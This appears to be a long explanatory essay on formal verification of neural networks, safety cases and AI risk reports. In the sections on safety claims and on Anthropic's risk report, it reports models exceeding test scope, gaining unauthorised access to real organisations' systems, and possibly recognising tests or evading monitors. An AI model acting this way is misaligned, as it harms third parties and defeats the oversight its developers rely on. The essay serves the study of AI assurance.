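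This hardness comes from extremely long inputs. A transformer of size N in this class can count to about 2 to the power 2ᴺ, and the shortest text it accepts may be roughly that long. Ignoring constants, N = 10 gives more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens. Real models have a maximum input length. If that length counts towards the size of the problem, running the transformer once can confirm a proposed text in polynomial time, so the question is in NP. It may still be very hard, but the EXPSPACE result no longer applies.

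Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete. A "no" answer to a coNP problem can be confirmed in polynomial time given the right evidence, which here is a single harmful input. Yao assumes that the architecture can represent any yes-or-no function on a large finite set of inputs, and that "safe" means no catastrophe on any input. According to Großmann (2026) in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Agarwal (2026) shows that checking any non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for simple layered networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program, much as Rice's theorem would suggest.

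Yao goes further and calls perfect safety through machine learning a logical contradiction. Yao argues that people use learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, but that producing enough examples to teach safety would require that same list. This doesn't follow, because people can often judge whether an example is acceptable without being able to list the rules behind their judgement. A developer can also train a network first and then prove one narrow property of it, so the guarantee comes from the proof and not from the examples.

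Großmann accepts that all these hardness results are about the worst case. A developer needs a proof about only one network, and can choose the property to prove or even change the network. One set of problems in VNN-COMP uses Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network as another that computes the same function but is harder to verify. The difficulty therefore depends on how a network computes its outputs as well as on what they are, so a developer can try to make a network easier to verify without changing its outputs.

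Trained networks can still be hard to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed another set of problems, ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It left 2,994 unanswered, even though the networks had been trained to make proofs easier.

### What verifiers can prove

α,β-CROWN also won the 2026 contest. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Here are some of its results:

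| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | about 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions over ranges of aircraft states | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to some or all pixels | 18 proved |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 123 proved, 77 unresolved |
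| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | The class stays the same throughout a region around a sentence's paraphrases | 418 proved, 662 refuted |

Each proof about the network with 138 million weights covers only inputs close to one image. The aircraft networks are about 10,000 times smaller, and the proofs about them cover much broader ranges of situations. In the original experiments on these networks, some of the problems took days to solve, and the runs on others never finished. In the contest, three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds each.

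The sentence classifiers come closest to people's concerns about chatbots. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Each sentence becomes a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks every point in a box that contains the sentence's paraphrases. Many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a refuted property doesn't necessarily mean a real question would fool the classifier.

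Verifiers are programs and can be wrong. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than the winner, but the designers had removed problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that always returned "proved" would probably have scored just as well. On other problems, ACT gave ten answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Even the winner made one such error, on a set of problems designed to contain hidden counterexamples. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run on rounded numbers, so a proof may fail for inputs very close to the boundary. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

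The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Proofs about language models are at a much earlier stage. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked mainly with GPT-2, a model from 2019. They studied the more readable networks that researchers train to stand in for part of a model, and proved limits, for single layers, on how far the stand-in can differ from the original when someone replaces words with synonyms. They write that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs about attention in GPT-2's first two layers. In the second layer, its method certified 47.9% of queries for very small changes to the input, while the linear bounds that work well on image networks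 certified 0.2%.

Better verifiers would not remove every obstacle, because models lack some desirable properties. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's most likely next token in 21% of cases, so no method can prove that the prediction stays the same in those cases.

### What the proof should be about

A verifier needs its specification in mathematical terms. That is easy for "the backup folder has the same contents after the run as before", but not for "the agent does no harm", which has no agreed formal version. Harm might include sending a copy of the backup to a stranger, or keeping a file that the law required the company to delete.

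Großmann divides the difficulty into three problems. First, people have to decide what the target should be, since instructions, intentions and values can conflict. Second, they have to find out what others want and what an action will lead to. Third, the target may change, partly because AI systems influence what people come to accept. These problems are strong reasons to doubt that anyone will write a complete specification of "aligned", but much weaker reasons to doubt that people can specify narrow properties such as the one about the backup folder.

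A proof about real-world effects also needs a model of the world that describes what each action leads to. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a protein binds to its target. As far as anyone knows, the work is harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related mechanism, and the same help could now assist someone who wants to misuse the pathogen. A proof written before anyone knew about the pathogen could not have taken it into account.

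Ordinary software can cause the same problem. At PocketOS, the cloud provider's interface wiped the backups after an agent deleted the main database. Even a valid proof that the agent could never send a command to delete a backup would not have protected the backups if it used a model in which they survive the loss of the database.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose to make these assumptions explicit. Their approach has three parts:

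- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof may set a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. For the file-tidying agent, the world model would describe the folders, the permissions and the effect of each command. The proof would have to show that no command the agent can issue leads to a forbidden result, so nobody would have to predict which commands it will choose.

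Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to mathematical models and never directly to the world. Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI involve things too complex to model well enough, such as the human body. One reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. If nobody knows whether a command also wipes the backups, the model can include both possibilities, and the proof has to cover both. This works for file storage, but in Großmann's example, a model that allowed for every possible pathogen might rule out most useful research on proteins.

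A drone problem in VNN-COMP is a small version of the proposal. Researchers trained a small network to control a simulated drone, along with a function V that should fall as the drone approaches stable flight. The specification requires V to keep falling throughout a region of positions and speeds, so that a drone starting there settles into stable flight. The two best tools resolved all 80 cases, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But the world model in these problems is a small network that the researchers trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion. The proofs apply to that network and don't guarantee how a real drone will behave where the two differ.

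Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. In 2026 VNN-COMP adopted a more expressive specification language, in which one statement can involve several networks and nonlinear formulas. The new language helps people state properties precisely, but they still have to work out which properties matter and how the world behaves.

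### Proofs about the software around a model

The backups can be safe even if nobody can prove anything about the model. Suppose the agent can reach them only through a storage program that accepts 20 types of command, and someone proves that none of the 20 types can change a backup. The backups are intact at the start and remain intact after each command, so no sequence of commands can change them. The proof needs only 20 cases, although there are about 10³⁹⁰ possible sequences of 300 commands. It also covers every model that might send the commands, including one that tries to destroy the backups.

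Such proofs have been rare because they took so much work. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the correctness proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

AI could reduce the work that formal verification takes. An early report from the software company Galois, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, found that Claude Code could complete many complicated proof steps but needed a person to manage the project.

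The effort required also depends on what a proof has to establish. The seL4 proof shows that the code does everything its specification requires. A proof that only rules out memory errors usually takes less work, but it doesn't show that the program gives the right answers. It can still be valuable, because attackers often use memory errors to take control of software.

People don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small, verified program checks each step and rejects an invalid proof, after which the AI can try again (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). But the checker doesn't test whether the theorem is the one people needed. For example, an AI might correctly prove that no command deletes a backup, even though one command can overwrite a backup with an empty file. Someone still has to read the theorem's statement carefully, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

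### Whether trained networks can be made provable

Programmers can write software so that it is easier to verify. They divide it into parts, state what each part requires and guarantees, and rewrite any part that is hard to prove correct. In the language Dafny, they can write these statements into the program itself, and an automatic tool tries to prove them. Nobody writes such statements for the layers of an ordinary trained network. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, and nothing in that process favours weights that are easy to reason about.

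Developers can change this by rewarding provability during training. In certified training, the score that training tries to improve also depends on bounds like the ones in the first example, which encourages weights for which those bounds are tight. Kaulen's figures for networks that sort small images into ten categories show the price:

| Network | Largest change to each pixel | Correct on the original images | Proved correct for every such change | Unresolved |
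|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

Requiring protection against larger changes greatly reduced accuracy. The wider network was slightly more accurate than the standard one, but fewer of its answers had proofs, at least partly because the verifier ran out of time more often. If that pattern holds for larger networks, the most capable models will also be the hardest to verify.

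Ladner and Althoff propose dividing a language model into parts, as programmers do with software. Each block of layers would have a set of allowed inputs, and a verifier would prove that the block's outputs always fall within the set allowed for the next block. Chaining these proofs would cover the whole model without a single enormous calculation. For now the sets are too small to join up. In one example from the sixth layer of GPT-2, they would have to be about five times larger. Training a stand-in for that layer with verification in mind helped, lowering the proven limit on its error by about 90%.

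For some jobs, a developer can have the model write an ordinary program and a proof that the program is correct. The program then does the work, so the model no longer needs to be predictable. This would work for removing duplicate files, because "duplicate" has an exact definition, but it wouldn't help the agent decide which of the company's projects are finished.

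## What safety assurance can rest on

Nobody can yet prove that the file-tidying agent will judge correctly which projects are finished, so anyone deciding whether to use it has to combine weaker kinds of evidence. In industries such as nuclear power and railways, engineers do this by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for using the agent on one company's server, where the backups are locked, doesn't cover using it in a hospital.

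AI developers have only recently begun to write such arguments. Anthropic published the first one about misalignment in 2025, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a separate team at Anthropic checked the facts and wrote a critique, and the evaluator METR reviewed a version with fewer redactions. Both disagreed with some details or framing but agreed that the risk was very low.

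### Four claims and the predictions they need

A case for the file-tidying agent might rest on any of these claims:

| Claim | For the file-tidying agent | Prediction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It can't work out how to get past the lock on the backups | An upper limit on what anyone could get the model to do |
| Tendency | It could delete a backup but almost never does | A rate forecast for real jobs |
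| Surroundings | The storage program refuses every command to change a backup | A guarantee that covers every command |
| Detection | Someone will notice a deletion while the files are still recoverable | An estimate of how quickly and reliably people or monitors notice |

Irreducibility barely weakens a claim that a model can't do something if the model falls far short of doing it. A model that fails at every early step of an attack won't complete the attack, whatever commands it tries. The claim gets harder to support when testers run out of tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, and couldn't find one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed other evidence, such as the trend in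 earlier models. Since nobody knows how to calculate a large model's abilities from its weights, testers have to keep inventing harder tasks and running the model on them.

Irreducibility hardly weakens a claim about a model's tendencies, because testers can count failures without predicting any single run. Such a claim depends much more on the setting in which the model was tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Neither this rate nor a low rate measured in office work would be a good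 guide to the model's behaviour in the other setting.

A safety claim about the model's surroundings doesn't require anyone to predict the model's behaviour, provided that the limits are in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which they weren't. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

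Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. In the letter, which it later walked back, the company said such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems, but not whether Claude recognised that they were real and carried on anyway. That is a question about Claude's tendencies, and repairing the network doesn't answer it.

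Irreducibility weakens this claim when a permitted action sets off a process that nobody can foresee. Locking the backups protects them from every command the agent can send, but it doesn't limit what happens after the agent emails a customer, because that depends on what the customer does next.

Detection only has to be faster than the damage. If people need a time t₁ to notice a failure and t₂ to stop it, and the harm becomes irreversible after t₃, the requirement is

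t₁ + t₂ < t₃.

Irreducibility can make t₁ long when each command looks harmless and only the combined result does damage, because a monitor might have to work through the remaining steps to detect the harm. The known failures have had simpler causes. Anthropic's first scan for the cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. In August 2026 the company found the fourth incident in that set, seven months after it happened in January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes another late discovery, an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. A seven-month delay is tolerable if the company keeps backups for a year, but not if it overwrites them every month.

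Repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause harm would probably have to try several times and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. If a monitor catches half of all attempts, the chance that it misses ten in a row is about 1 in 1,000. That figure assumes the misses are independent, but a model that has found a method the monitor can't detect may use it all ten times without being caught.

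### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines all four kinds of claim. Its section on misalignment assesses the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and make a later catastrophe more likely. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

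The first of the section's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight undetected. The claims about what the models tend to do depend on this claim about what they can't do, because a clean record is much weaker evidence if a model could have hidden its misbehaviour.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic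 left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

A simple calculation shows why it matters that the agreement rested on inability. Multiply the chance that a model has a harmful tendency, the chance that it could succeed if nobody intervened, and the chance that nobody would stop it. With invented figures:

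| | Harmful tendency | Able to succeed | Nobody stops it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| More capable model | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |

The risk rises fiftyfold even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned and the monitoring is no worse. To bring it back to 0.05%, the developer would have to reduce the product of the other two chances from 5% to 0.1%.

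In practice those two chances may change. A more capable model may be better at recognising tests, finding faults in access controls and avoiding monitors, so the other claims can weaken just as the developer starts to depend on them. The limitations Anthropic lists for its argument include the possibilities that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

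A model's inability to cause serious harm may not remain a basis for approval for long. METR (2026) reported that agents could already recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, including some that would take people weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger of AI automating AI research, this time with extensive access to private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

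The evidence that would have to replace inability as a basis for safety assurance is not ready. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. Neither problem comes from irreducibility, because a model whose behaviour could be predicted by a shortcut could still pass a badly designed test.

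### What people conclude from unpredictability

In an interview with Joe Walker, quoted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, Wolfram says that any set of constraints on AI will always have an unexpected consequence, because of irreducibility. When he was about to let ChatGPT run code on his computer, he realised that it needed constraints, but a rule against changing any file would have ruled out much of what he wanted it to do. Irreducibility suggests a more general trade-off. A system that performs only computations whose results people can foresee can't do work that has no shortcut, which may be what people most need computers for.

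This trade-off applies to exact behaviour, but a constraint only has to rule out one harmful result. A commenter on the interview mentions object-capability security, a way of designing software so that a program can use only the resources someone has given it. Wolfram could give the model access to a single folder, where it could run programs of any complexity but couldn't reach the rest of his files. How much this limits the model's usefulness depends on the job.

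Wolfram also agrees with Walker that alignment can't be defined mathematically. But the main reason he gives is that people and cultures want different things, which would be true even if every computation had a shortcut. He proposes writing a couple of hundred principles, such as "an AI must always have an owner", for people to choose from. Another commenter objects that Wolfram has just said this kind of framework would fail. Such a list might still help people agree on what they want, but it wouldn't guarantee that a system complied.

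Yampolskiy is more pessimistic. In *On Controllability of AI*, he argues that people can't fully control advanced AI and therefore can't make it fully safe, partly because they can't fully predict or verify it. One of his arguments imagines ordering a perfectly obedient AI to disobey. Whether the AI follows the order or refuses it, it disobeys. This shows that no machine can follow every possible order, but a machine that rejected this one could still follow all the others.

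The word "fully" weakens the wider conclusion, because no bridge or medicine is fully safe either, and an impossibility proof doesn't show how large the remaining risk is. Any constant risk does eventually lead to disaster. A 0.1% chance each year, for example, adds up to a 63% chance over 1,000 years. But if people halved that 0.1% risk every year, the total would never exceed 0.2%. Even a 0.2% risk of human extinction may be far too much, which is a serious argument against building such systems, but that argument depends on how much risk is acceptable and how fast the risk can fall.

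Großmann also rejects a final guarantee, but draws a different lesson. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants AI development to stop until someone solves alignment. Großmann replies that people can't solve alignment once and for all, and that waiting for a solution may delay measures society needs now. On this view, safety is continuing work: watching what AI does to society, repeatedly reassessing which uses to restrict, and holding the people who deploy agents accountable for them.

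A safety case for a single system doesn't automatically cover a group. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for the model. Organisations of several such agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. A system can also change the world it was tested in. In predictive policing, a model sends more officers to an area, they record more crime there, and the model learns from those records to send still more. This can happen even if the officers record crime accurately wherever they go.

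Großmann is right that safety work can't end at approval, but continuing it depends on people being able to learn from a failure and correct it. If the first serious failure is irreversible, the evidence has to be good enough before release, and calling safety a process doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed. Verification and continuing work can also support each other. A proof that no command changes the backups lets people focus on harms that no proof rules out, as long as they check that the storage program hasn't changed.

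Others would build only systems simple enough to certify. Melo and colleagues propose building machines from operations already proved to be aligned, and guaranteed safe AI has a similar aim. A proof has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the system being too weak to do harm. But people want AI agents largely for jobs without an exact specification. If nobody can certify an agent for such a job, a company must do without one or use an uncertified one, and its competitors may use an uncertified one. Certifying the simple parts that stand between the agent and serious damage is more practical, though it leaves the agent's judgement without a guarantee.

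### Aircraft and systems that adapt

Engineers already approve machines whose exact behaviour they can't predict. Turbulence is chaotic, so nobody designing an airliner can know the gusts it will meet over decades of flying. US rules for large aeroplanes replace them with a family of standard gusts, whose speed is

U(s) = (U₀/2) × (1 − cos(πs/H)).

Here s is the distance the aircraft has flown into the gust, U₀ is the gust's peak speed, which depends partly on altitude, and H is the distance over which the gust builds to that peak. Engineers try values of H from 30 to 350 feet to find those that strain the structure most.

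An aircraft's structure must carry the highest load expected in service without harmful permanent bending, and 1.5 times that load for three seconds without breaking. In 2006 a wing of the Airbus A380 broke in a ground test at about 1.45 times the expected load, and Airbus strengthened the design. Airlines keep inspecting aircraft for cracks after approval, and regulators can order changes to a whole fleet after an accident.

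The margin of 1.5 is useful because a wing that survives a large load will normally survive a smaller one in the same direction. Tasks for language models have no comparable ordering, so passing a hard test doesn't guarantee success on an easier job. For example, an agent may reorganise a million files correctly and then delete the wrong folder because of an unusual name.

Unlike the air around an aircraft, an AI agent can also search for weaknesses. Suppose an agent's access controls have a gap that one command in 10,000 would exploit. An agent that issues 100 commands without looking for gaps has about a 1% chance of hitting it. One that keeps trying to find a gap has a 63% chance after 10,000 independent random attempts, and one that can read the controls' source code may find it almost immediately. A safety margin based on the first agent would be far too small for the other two.

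Antibiotics are a closer comparison, because bacteria adapt. A trial may show that a drug cures 95% of infections, but heavy use favours resistant bacteria, so the cure rate can fall even if the drug stays the same. Doctors can still rely on antibiotics because laboratories keep testing for resistance and there are often other drugs to try. AI developers can likewise keep testing and keep older models available, but AI models, unlike bacteria, can learn from published descriptions of their tests. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which further training on texts about evaluation procedures made models refuse harmful requests more often in safety tests. Publishing how a test works lets outsiders check it, but the description can also end up in the next model's training data and raise that model's score without making it safer in use.
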